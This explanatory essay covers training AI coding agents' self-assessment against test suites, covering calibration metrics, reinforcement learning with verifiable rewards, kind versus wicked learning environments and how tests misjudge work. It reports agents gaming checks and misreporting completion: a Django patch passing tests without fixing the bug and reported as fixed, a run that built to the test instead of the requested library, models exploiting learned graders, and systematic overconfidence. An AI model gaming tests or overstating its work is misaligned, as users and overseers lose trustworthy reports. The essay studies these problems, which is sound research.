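# Test suites and verifiers as feedback for training AI self-assessment

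## Self-assessment, calibration and automated graders

A coding agent is a language model that can read, edit and run software on someone's behalf. Given a bug report, it writes a patch, which is a set of changes meant to fix the bug. Suppose the agent submits a patch and reports 90% confidence that it works. That number is a self-assessment, the model's own statement of whether its work is correct or complete. Someone deciding whether to review the patch by hand would like to rely on it.

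If an agent says it is 90% confident that a patch works, the result for that one patch can hardly prove it wrong, because 90% is compatible with both success and failure. But if the agent gives 90% for a hundred patches, about ninety should work. At the scale on which companies train models, checking which ones worked is nearly always the job of a grader, an automatic procedure that passes or fails a model's work. For code, the usual grader is a test suite, a set of programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. A developer can also train the model by scoring its stated confidence against the grader's result, in which case the quality of the grader matters a great deal.

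Without outside feedback, agents are not good at assessing their own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software projects. After each attempt, a second copy of the same model reviewed the patch and estimated the chance that it was right. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of its patches passed. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77% against a pass rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61% against 27%. In one case, the estimate rose from 72% before any code was written to 92% by the time the patch was finished, but the patch failed.

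### Calibration and discrimination

Those averages show one defect, but confidence can be wrong in two separate ways, through poor calibration or poor discrimination. Confidence is well calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so work given 70% is right 70% of the time. It discriminates well when correct work gets higher confidence than incorrect work, even if the probabilities are all too high or too low.

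Take ten patches, six of which work, and three ways of attaching confidence to them.

| Stated confidence | Difference in mean confidence | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Inflated: 90% for each working patch, 80% for each broken one | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.262 |
| Mixed: 80% for five patches (four work), 40% for the other five (two work) | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.200 |

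The flat statements are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which patch to check, because they give every patch the same confidence. The inflated statements perfectly separate the working patches from the broken ones, but they still give the broken patches an 80% chance of working. They follow an example in *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) of a person answering general-knowledge questions.

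The second and third columns both measure discrimination. The simpler measure, which *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* uses for human subjects, is mean confidence on right answers minus mean confidence on wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct attempt has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance level. The two measures differ on the lower rows of the table because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, not on the distance between them.

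Expected calibration error measures calibration alone. One sorts the attempts into bins by stated confidence (ten bins is a common choice), takes the difference between average confidence and the fraction correct in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of attempts in it. For the inflated statements, the 90% bin holds six patches that all work, a difference of 0.1, and the 80% bin holds four that all fail, a difference of 0.8. That gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. (Ten attempts are enough to show the arithmetic and far too few to measure a real model.)

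The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average, over all attempts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The flat statements are off by 0.4 on six patches and by 0.6 on four, so their score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. The inflated statements score slightly worse, at 0.262, despite their perfect ordering, and the mixed statements score best, at 0.20.

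In Fleming and Lau's decomposition, each score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus resolution, which measures how well the statements sort attempts into groups with different success rates. The variance is 0.24 in every row because six in ten attempts succeed. The flat statements have no calibration penalty and no resolution. The inflated statements have the highest possible resolution, 0.24, but their calibration penalty of 0.262 more than offsets it. The mixed statements have no calibration penalty and a resolution of 0.04.

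Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score because he worried about forecasters "playing the system" by announcing whatever the scoring method favoured instead of what they believed. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) illustrates it with ten rain forecasts that score 0.19, where lower is better. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier's version counts the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, so both figures halve in the modern form. He wanted the score to have a property that statisticians now call propriety. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster states its true probability. For example, if a patch has a 60% chance of working, saying 60% gives an expected score of 0.24 in the modern form, while saying 90%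 gives 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

Miscalibration is much the easier of the two defects to fix. Relabelling the inflated statements, 90% as 100% and 80% as 0%, reduces the Brier score to zero, but no relabelling improves the flat ones. Kaddour and colleagues found something similar in GPT-5.2-Codex, where fitting a simple correction curve to the stated probabilities afterwards cut expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. This kind of correction rescales the probabilities without reordering them, and the AUROC of the original statements was 0.58. A user of the corrected probabilities would know how often the agent fails but have little idea which patches to check.

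### How a grader trains a model

Most training against automatic graders is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward for a model's attempt depends on whether it passes or fails. The best-known example is the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this training in detail. Each round of training has four steps.

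1. The current model writes several independent attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question and 32 questions per round.
2. The grader checks each attempt and returns 1 or 0.
3. The training program compares each attempt with its group, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation: $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}) / \text{std}$. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each pass gets about +1.73 and each fail about −0.58.
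4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with positive values become more likely and those with negative values less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalises drift away from an earlier copy of the model. Then the next round begins with fresh attempts.

Because of the comparison in step 3, a pass counts for more when it is rare. If all 16 attempts pass, or all fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This simple loop raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9% without human-written solutions to imitate.

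Everything in the loop depends on step 2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, sorts graders by what they compare the work with. An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer, by matching text, by numerical tolerance or by algebra. It ignores the reasoning, and a crude one will treat "0.5" as different from "1/2". Unit tests compare the behaviour of submitted code with expected behaviour, but only on the inputs included in the tests. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks use the projects' own tests, some to check the requested change and others to detect damage to existing functions.

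Gupta and Joshi group formal proof checkers with unit tests because both execute the submission, but proof checkers establish something different enough to belong in a separate category. A proof in a language such as Lean is a computer file, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. A pass covers all cases, rather than the sample that unit tests cover. The kernel checks the proof against a formal statement of the theorem, which someone had to translate from ordinary mathematics.

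A judging model is a language model that rates work using a reference answer, a list of criteria (a rubric) or only its instructions. It can grade essays and medical advice, which test suites cannot, but its verdict is itself model output. DeepSeek kept such learned graders out of its mathematics and coding rewards after finding that models learn to exploit them.

### What a pass-or-fail reward leaves out

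None of those four steps involves the agent's confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a pass-or-fail reward scores a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance the same as a confident error. An agent with a 20% chance of guessing correctly therefore has an expected reward of 0.2 if it guesses and 0 if it declines to answer, so guessing is the better choice however small the chance. If the agent also states a probability, the reward is the same whether it writes 20% or 100%.

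RLVR favours reliable methods over guesswork in one sense, because reliable methods pass more often over many attempts. But it doesn't reward the model for telling the reader whether a given answer came from a reliable method or a guess.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from many of the questions so that the model would often have reason for doubt. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. When asked for its confidence, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.37, an expected calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Its error rate was also 37%, so a model that always stated 100% confidence would have produced the same numbers. Calibration error had fallen from 0.53, but higher accuracy with near-total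 confidence is enough to explain the drop. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly moved, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. To fix this, Damani and colleagues used a calibration reward, which adds a score for the stated confidence to the reward for a correct answer.

### Passing, being correct, and being what the user wanted

Such a reward still needs an outcome to score the confidence against, and "the patch works" can mean three things. The patch may pass the tests. It may be correct, meaning that it does what the task specifies in every case the task covers. Or it may be what the user wanted, which includes requirements that nobody wrote into a test and perhaps some that nobody wrote down.

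*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) documents a patch that meets only the lowest of these standards. The task was to fix a bug in the web framework Django. Programs often hold output back briefly, and a "flush" command forces it out, but Django's output wrapper did not pass that command to the underlying stream. The official test writes some text, calls flush, writes more text, and checks that the stream received a flush at some point. An agent running the model Qwen3-Coder added a flush to the *write* command and left the flush command itself ineffective. The test passed because the writes had triggered a flush, and the agent reported the bug as fixed. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after the first write and then called flush, the call did not reach the stream. The patch also broke output streams that accept writes but have no flush command, which had worked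 before. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a patch can pass a reasonable test, which the correct repair also passes, without fixing the bug.

Work can also behave correctly and still not be what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library, a package that other programmers could plug into their own applications. The 222 tests had to run against a demonstration page, since a table's behaviour is visible only when the table is displayed. In one run with access to the test results, an agent using GPT-5.5 passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file for the demonstration page and no library. Claude Opus 4.7 passed all 222 in several runs with a library that the page used. These scores differ by only one test, even though the GPT-5.5 run did not produce what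 was requested.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 patches by AI agents as if deciding whether to accept them. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of human-written patches that the projects had in fact adopted). The maintainers rejected some patches as incorrect, because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others for poor code quality, though these may well have been correct. The agents, none newer than late 2025, had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments, so the study is better evidence of what a pass means than of what agents could manage with feedback.

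Even the strictest grader can accept a correct proof of the wrong problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel gives mathematical certainty that a proof establishes the formal statement, but no assurance that the statement matches the problem its author had in mind. For example, writing "natural number" where the original problem said "integer" is enough to change the theorem.

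RLVR aims only at the first target. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows formally that the training objective depends on the total probability of acceptance, so it does not distinguish correct responses from wrongly accepted ones. Research on self-assessment also tends to merge the targets. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), a study of how models rate their own work, counts a patch as correct when it passes all of the benchmark's tests. This convention is reasonable, but it means the results compare models' ratings with test outcomes, which can differ from actual correctness.

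Faulty tests may have distorted Kaddour and colleagues' pass rates. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, some because the tests reject correct code and others because they accept incomplete fixes. In the extreme case where every broken task caused a correct patch to be recorded as a failure, the true success rates would be about 65%, 52% and 57%, compared with the models' own estimates of 73%, 77% and 61%. The models would still be overconfident, though Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, but the size of the overconfidence can't be determined from these data.

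A model that learns from a grader how confident to be learns, at best, the probability that its work will pass, but a person who reads "90%" takes it as the probability that they got what they asked for. Whether automated graders can teach trustworthy self-assessment depends on how much the three targets differ and whether a model can learn to aim for them. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in human experts. Experts' judgment improves with experience in "kind" settings, where feedback matches the situation in which they will apply what they learned, but can go wrong in "wicked" settings, where it does not.

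## What makes feedback kind or wicked

The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the contrast between kind and wicked environments in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*. One of his examples is an early 20th-century hospital doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and the patients did fall ill, because he didn't wash his hands between patients. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), retell the story as Hogarth's most compelling case of an environment that produces wrong intuitions. The doctor's feedback was plentiful and easy to read, but because he was spreading the disease himself, it didn't show how well he could predict it.

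### Learning in one setting, judging in another

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines these environments by comparing the setting where people acquire information with the setting where they use it to make predictions or choices. The environment is kind if the two settings match closely and wicked if they don't. A close match is necessary for accurate judgment but doesn't guarantee it, since people can draw bad conclusions from good evidence. The definition therefore helps locate the source of a mistake, which is the learner in a kind environment but may be the task alone in a wicked one.

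The match can fail in several ways. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, an essay by Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes the paper's scheme, which calls the information available during learning L and the information that matters in the target setting T. L may contain only part of T, contain all of T along with information that doesn't matter in the target setting, partly overlap with T, or be unrelated to it.

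L is only part of T when experience leaves something out. Brooker's example is the Chernobyl nuclear plant, whose operators had no experience of the design errors that made the reactor dangerous. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the fatal test, later asked how operators should have compensated for errors they did not know about. A coding model is in a similar position if its training tasks all use well-formed input but a user's program has to read damaged files.

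Experience can also mislead by including cases that don't apply. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. A few of the signs they relied on were the opposite of those that indicate infection in adults. A nurse who moved there from a general hospital ward, where she had seen some sick infants but also many sick adults, would have to disregard part of what she learned from the adults.

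Partial overlap combines both problems. Firefighters who learned on ordinary house fires may face a skyscraper fire that has damaged the heat shielding on the building's supports. Much of what they know about flames still applies, but some of it holds only for houses, and they have had no chance to learn about the supports.

The last possibility is that L and T are unrelated. Kahneman and Klein argue that public information is unlikely to predict how a particular stock will perform, because the price would already reflect it. If they are right, a trader who studies old price charts and then makes a few lucky picks becomes confident in a skill that doesn't exist.

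### Regular cues and a chance to learn them

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions were often very good. They agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. People must also have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

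Cues can be valid without making the outcome certain. Poker involves plenty of luck, but a skilled player can still learn to recognise a favourable bet. In a large study of long-term political forecasting by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, however, experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was impossible. By the time Larrick and Feiler reviewed this literature in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers broadly agreed that expert judgment exists but emerges only under identifiable conditions.

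Those conditions can hold for one part of a job and fail for another. Kahneman and Klein call the result fractionated expertise. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. People find it hard to see where their own skill ends, because they often feel confident when the evidence is consistent, even if it is weak. For the same reason, a model that writes good code is not necessarily good at judging its own code.

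Missing feedback can also sustain false confidence for a long time. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, summarise their 1978 model of people who act only on their favourable judgments and so never find out whether the unfavourable ones were right. An employer, for example, learns how its new staff perform but not how the rejected applicants would have.

Suppose a manager interviews 100 applicants and hires 20. The interviews have no predictive value, and 80% of any group would do well after the firm's training. The manager sees 16 of the 20 succeed and concludes that the interviews work. If hired, 64 of the 80 rejected applicants would have succeeded, which is the same rate, but the manager never finds this out. In Einhorn and Hogarth's model, the outcome depends on how common success is, how selective the person is, and whether being chosen itself improves the result,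 as it does here through training. They found a wide range of conditions in which people could become and stay overconfident in poor judgment.

### How well people learn to be calibrated

Without feedback, people tend to be overconfident. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, describes experiments from 1977 in which people were 65% to 70% confident and right about half the time. In one, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia and were right 53% of the time.

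Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips of the research up to 1976, found that they were quite well calibrated and that most other people were not. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler did much of the work on forecasters. Their *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (1973) described three experiments in four US forecast offices. For *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974), they asked forecasters for a range of temperatures and the probability that the day's high or low would fall inside it. Ranges given a 50% probability contained the actual temperature 45% of the time, and those given a 75% probability contained it 73% of the time. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), also by Murphy and Winkler, reported that forecasters' probabilities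 were reliable in routine work as well as in experiments.

By contrast, when clinic doctors put a patient's chance of pneumonia at nearly 90%, only about one in five of those patients had it. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981) reports this result from a study of about 1,500 patients with coughs, which used chest X-rays to determine who had pneumonia.

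The theory of kind and wicked environments offers one explanation for the difference between forecasters and doctors. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, whatever the forecast was. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a cough may never learn whether the patient had pneumonia, since most coughs clear up anyway. But forecasters also have statistical guidance, training, and records of how often it rains, and doctors may err on the high side when estimating the chance of pneumonia because missing a case is worse than treating a cold. The comparison is therefore consistent with the theory but doesn't show how much of the difference is due to feedback.

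Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tested the effect of feedback more directly. People made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received comprehensive feedback on their calibration after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The benefit carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

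Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) noted that the training had failed to carry over to questions that called for the same kind of answer but had different content. If people had learned only how to translate a feeling of certainty into a number, the skill should have worked for any subject, so translation could not be the whole problem. The researchers suspected that people also give too much weight to evidence for the answer they have already chosen.

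*The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on a research project for the US Navy that ended in 1983, describes a follow-up about a year after the training. Fifteen trained people, 12 untrained people and eight researchers who studied confidence answered 500 general-knowledge questions. The trained group had kept some of its advantage, although six of its members had seen the same questions during training. The researchers had largely eliminated their average overconfidence, but they were no better than untrained people at giving higher confidence to what they knew than to what they didn't. They had, in effect, lowered all their estimates, much as Kaddour and colleagues' correction curve lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's.

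The form of the feedback matters too. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Learning only the outcomes did little, while statistics on their own calibration helped. Stone and Opel (2000), who used slides of artworks, found that feedback on people's performance reduced overconfidence and that information about the subject matter improved discrimination, but neither did both. General warnings against overconfidence have no such effect, according to Perceptronics' review.

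These experiments offer only limited support for conclusions about expertise. *Developing expert political judgment*, a later study of forecasting tournaments, criticizes earlier work for relying heavily on students with little motivation, single-session tasks and very short training. A training program also has an advantage over the people in Benson and Önkal's study because it can score every stated probability against its outcome and adjust the model accordingly, without anyone having to remember how often "80%" was right.

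### Is programming a kind environment?

*Kind and Wicked* (2024), a blog post, classes computer science as a kind environment because programming languages have well-defined syntax and because compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run, flag errors immediately. This is true of syntax errors, but a program can compile without errors and still calculate the wrong tax.

Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay on expertise in business, objects to treating kindness as a property of a whole field. A field is ill-structured if the same concept takes very different forms from case to case, as a heart attack does in different patients, whereas a Python loop works the same way in every program. How much a concept varies doesn't determine whether someone receives useful feedback. In Hogarth's example, emergency-room doctors rarely see how their treatment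 turned out, because patients go home or move to another ward. A hospital could make that environment kinder by sending doctors the results, even though medicine would remain ill-structured.

The objection is right about feedback, and it also applies to well-structured fields such as programming, which can still be a wicked learning environment if the tests are bad. But better feedback can't supply cues that don't exist. Tetlock's experts might have learned to be less confident from a prompt and accurate record of their failures, but distant political events would still have been unpredictable.

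So "programming is kind" is too broad a claim to assess. The narrower claim, that test suites provide kind feedback for training a model's self-assessment, rests on five premises:

1. The model receives verdicts frequently.
2. Each verdict comes promptly after the work.
3. The verdict is unambiguous.
4. The verdict is valid for the real goal, so that a pass means the work does what the user needs.
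5. The training tasks are representative of those on which people will rely on the model's confidence.

According to this argument, if all five conditions hold, a model whose confidence is scored against a test suite can learn how much people should trust its work.

Even then, Kahneman and Klein's condition about cues has to hold. The model must be able to detect something about an attempt that is associated with success or failure. Otherwise it can do no better than state its average success rate every time. The AUROC of 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex could mean that the available cues were weak, or that nobody had trained the model to use them.

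### Frequent, prompt and unambiguous

The easiest premise to grant is that the feedback is frequent. Each of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's subjects made 2,200 judgments in the longer experiment. DeepSeek's training used 512 attempts per round, so the grader had scored more attempts than that by the end of the fifth round. It scored every attempt, including those a cautious programmer would have thrown away, so the training loop avoids the employer's problem of never seeing the rejected cases. The grader scored answers rather than confidence, but a calibration reward could use the same verdicts. Weather forecasters have the advantage of getting feedback throughout their careers, whereas a model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so what it learned about its own reliability has to last.

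Test results are also usually prompt, since many suites finish within seconds or minutes. A delay matters less for a training program than for a person, because the program keeps an exact record of the attempt. The amount of work between a decision and the feedback on it matters more than the time elapsed.

Suppose an agent spends several hours building a payment system. It misreads the format of the bank's data, later warns correctly that the refund code looks fragile, and finally fails the test suite. DeepSeek's loop applies one value to the whole attempt, so training makes the warning less likely along with the misreading. Over many attempts, training should favor good warnings if they tend to accompany success, but the signal is weak, and long attempts take a lot of compute to repeat. A probability stated at the end is probably easier to train, because the verdict follows it directly.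 An interim claim that "the database part is finished" may never get a separate verdict.

Long tasks also make calibration harder to judge. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, examined when someone with consistent beliefs should expect to be well calibrated. Such a person should always expect to be if they learn the outcome of each event before assessing the next. Without that feedback, a person who regards a set of events as interchangeable should expect to be well calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent.

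Suppose the agent building the payment system writes ten components and, before testing any of them, gives each a 90% chance of working. If the components fail independently, about nine should work. But if all ten depend on the same reading of the bank's data, they may all work or all fail. Ten failures would then be evidence of one mistake, and ten successes would be little evidence that 90% was too low. Testing after each component would let the agent discover the misreading before it made the other nine estimates.

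Some consequences of a patch appear long after the tests have run. The patch may make the next change to the program harder, or open a security hole that nobody finds for a year. Test suites rarely give any feedback on these consequences.

A test result of 1 or 0 is far less ambiguous than "relative success in a job", Hogarth's example of a vague criterion, but the meaning of a 0 can still be unclear. Code may fail because it is wrong, because it rounds a number differently from the reference answer, or because the test machine ran out of time. If a suite requires all 222 of its tests to pass, a submission that fails one gets the same 0 as an empty file. This doesn't matter for a model that only has to predict the verdict, but it becomes a problem when the person reading the prediction takes "fail" to mean that the code is wrong.

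### Valid for the real goal

The typhoid doctor's feedback was frequent and clear but not valid. Validity here refers to the outcome measure, whereas Kahneman and Klein's "valid cues" are the signs used to predict an outcome. An agent may have excellent cues for predicting whether a patch will pass the tests, even if passing is a poor guide to whether the patch is good.

The Django patch with the ineffective flush command is one such failure. A model that is perfectly calibrated to the tests might give a patch a 90% chance of passing. If a project's maintainers would accept about half of passing patches, as in METR's study, and almost no failing ones, the chance that they would accept this patch is about 45%. More training against the same tests would not close that gap, because the model is already perfectly calibrated to them.

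Test suites can still be useful as feedback. How far a pass can be trusted varies between suites, and audits can measure it. A pass may be close to reliable for routine fixes in a project whose tests reflect years of bug reports. It is least reliable when the user wants something that is hard to test, such as readable code or a library that other programmers can reuse.

### Representative of later use

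Even a valid verdict applies to only one task, and users bring others. In Hogarth's terms, the tasks with usable tests are the learning setting (L), and everything people ask for is the target setting (T). Developers need tests to train against, so L favours problems that someone has already specified precisely. A user who writes "make the page feel faster" has supplied neither a specification nor a test. If calibration transfers as unevenly in models as it did in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's subjects, good calibration on the training tasks is weak evidence of good calibration on such requests.

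The choice of training problems can introduce a less obvious mismatch. Problems on which all attempts pass or all fail contribute nothing under DeepSeek's pass-or-fail method, so developers who want to save computing time have a reason to drop them and keep those of middling difficulty. This is sensible for teaching a model to solve problems, but the model may then rarely practise judging work that is almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail.

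Suppose an agent sees an unexplained error message in 60% of failed attempts and 20% of successful ones, and half of all attempts in training succeed. The agent's confidence in success should then be (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 25%, after an error message and 67% without one. These figures would be wrong for harder or easier tasks, where a different share of attempts succeeds.

| Tasks | Share of attempts that succeed | Right confidence after an error message | Right confidence without one |
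|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| Harder tasks in use | 10% | 4% | 18% |
| Easier tasks in use | 90% | 75% | 95% |

A model that carried its training figures over to the harder tasks would state 67% for work with an 18% chance of success. On the easier tasks it would be underconfident. Its discrimination within each set of tasks would be unharmed, because attempts without an error message are still the better ones, but its calibration would be wrong in both. (The example assumes that the message is as common among failures on hard tasks as among failures on easy ones, and likewise for successes.)

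People make a similar mistake. According to Perceptronics' report, they become more overconfident as questions get harder, because their confidence responds too little to how much they know. In a typical result, people were 80% confident on average but answered 65% of the questions correctly.

A model could avoid the mistake by recognising from the description that a task is unusually hard and lowering its confidence. To learn that, it needs practice on tasks at which it nearly always fails, and these are among the first that a filter removes. If the developer keeps them in the training set, the model can still learn from them under a calibration reward. When it fails all 16 attempts at a problem but states different probabilities of success, the attempts where it stated 10% score better than those where it stated 90%, so the training can favour the lower estimates.

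## How tests and other graders err

A test suite gives kind feedback only if its verdicts are mostly right. Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the suite runs it on [3, 1, 2], [5] and an empty list. One attempt removes duplicates before sorting, so it would turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. The suite passes this incorrect function, a false acceptance, because no test list contains the same number twice. Another attempt sorts every list correctly and names its function `sort_numbers`, but the tests call `arrange`, a name that appears nowhere in the task. The suite fails this correct function, a false rejection, because the tests stop with an error before any sorting happens.

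Each error has a rate. The false acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of incorrect attempts that pass. The false rejection rate, *b*, is the share of correct attempts that fail. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and gets 60 right:

| | Pass | Fail | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 correct attempts | 54 | 6 | *b* = 6/60 = 10% |
| 40 incorrect attempts | 10 | 30 | *a* = 10/40 = 25% |

Someone who sees only the verdicts will care instead about how often a pass or a failure is mistaken. Here 10 of the 64 passing attempts (16%) are incorrect, and 6 of the 36 failing attempts (17%) are correct. Those shares depend on the model as well as on the tests. If a weaker model got only 20 of 100 attempts right, the same *a* and *b* would give 18 correct passes and 20 incorrect ones, so more than half of its passes would be wrong. Auditors publish all of these fractions, and some count tasks instead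 of attempts, so percentages that look comparable often measure different things.

### Why tests give wrong verdicts

The function that drops duplicates passes because of low coverage, meaning that the tests leave out cases in which the work could be wrong. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, describe a real case from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The task was to change how Django hands a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, so the human-written patch converts the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which is text already, and 25 patches by AI agents passed without the conversion. They would fail on a password stored as a number. (The summary of the task that Yu and colleagues print doesn't mention numeric passwords, so one could argue about whether the agents should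 have thought of them.)

The test in this example runs the faulty line, but never on an input that exposes the fault. Programmers often measure coverage as the share of lines that the tests execute, so they would not find this problem by checking coverage. When Yu and colleagues generated additional tests for the benchmark, their first batch exposed wrong patches on 190 of the 500 tasks. Further tests aimed at unexecuted lines raised the number only to 198. They then wrote tests to catch deliberately faulty patches that looked plausible and passed all the earlier tests, which raised it to 251.

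Overly strict tests cause the opposite error, rejecting correct solutions that don't match one particular implementation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the original developer happened to create. The task description never mentions it, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error.

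Sometimes the tests are reasonable but the task statement is flawed. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests came from a change that fixed three separate problems, but the statement describes only one. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two. A statement can also steer models towards behaviour that the tests forbid. In the worst cases, the statement is empty. *Avalon-M1* (2026), an account of a large reinforcement learning run, reports that this was true of some tasks in *R2E-Gym*, a public collection of training tasks. During that run, the team merged 305 fixes of various kinds into 114 repositories of training tasks.

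Finally, some tests are flaky, meaning they can pass on one run and fail on another with the same code. The result may depend on timing, for instance, or on which other tests ran first. For *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026), researchers ran each version's test suite 30 times to measure energy use. Of 2,162 versions, 7 (0.32%) passed on some runs and failed on others, including one that failed 5 of its 30 runs.

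That rate is probably too low, since 30 runs can easily miss rare failures. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) points out that a test that fails 0.04% of the time has about a 1% chance of being exposed in 30 runs, but would almost certainly be exposed in 10,000. Flakiness also depends on the machine. In *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026), researchers reran 137 tests that an earlier study had recorded as flaky, and only 45.3% of them changed their verdict. Another 61 passed every time in up to 100 runs.

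Flaky tests mostly cause false rejections, because a submission usually has to pass every test. If each of 222 tests failed at random once in a thousand runs, independently of the others, correct code would fail the suite 20% of the time. False acceptances can also occur, because code with an intermittent bug will sometimes pass by luck.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to get rid of faulty tests. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any they flagged. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Tests were too strict in 35.5% of the tasks and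 checked for unstated requirements in 18.8%, while another 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% figure comes from tasks selected because o3 failed them, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Models keep failing a task whose tests reject correct work, so this selection favors broken tasks. The figure corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 tasks have such faults. The selection also made false acceptances hard to find. If a task's tests accepted bad patches, o3 would tend to pass it every time, and the auditors would never look at it.

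Strict tests can also favour models that have memorised the official fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. For one of these tasks, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. A model that solved the problem independently would probably fail such a test.

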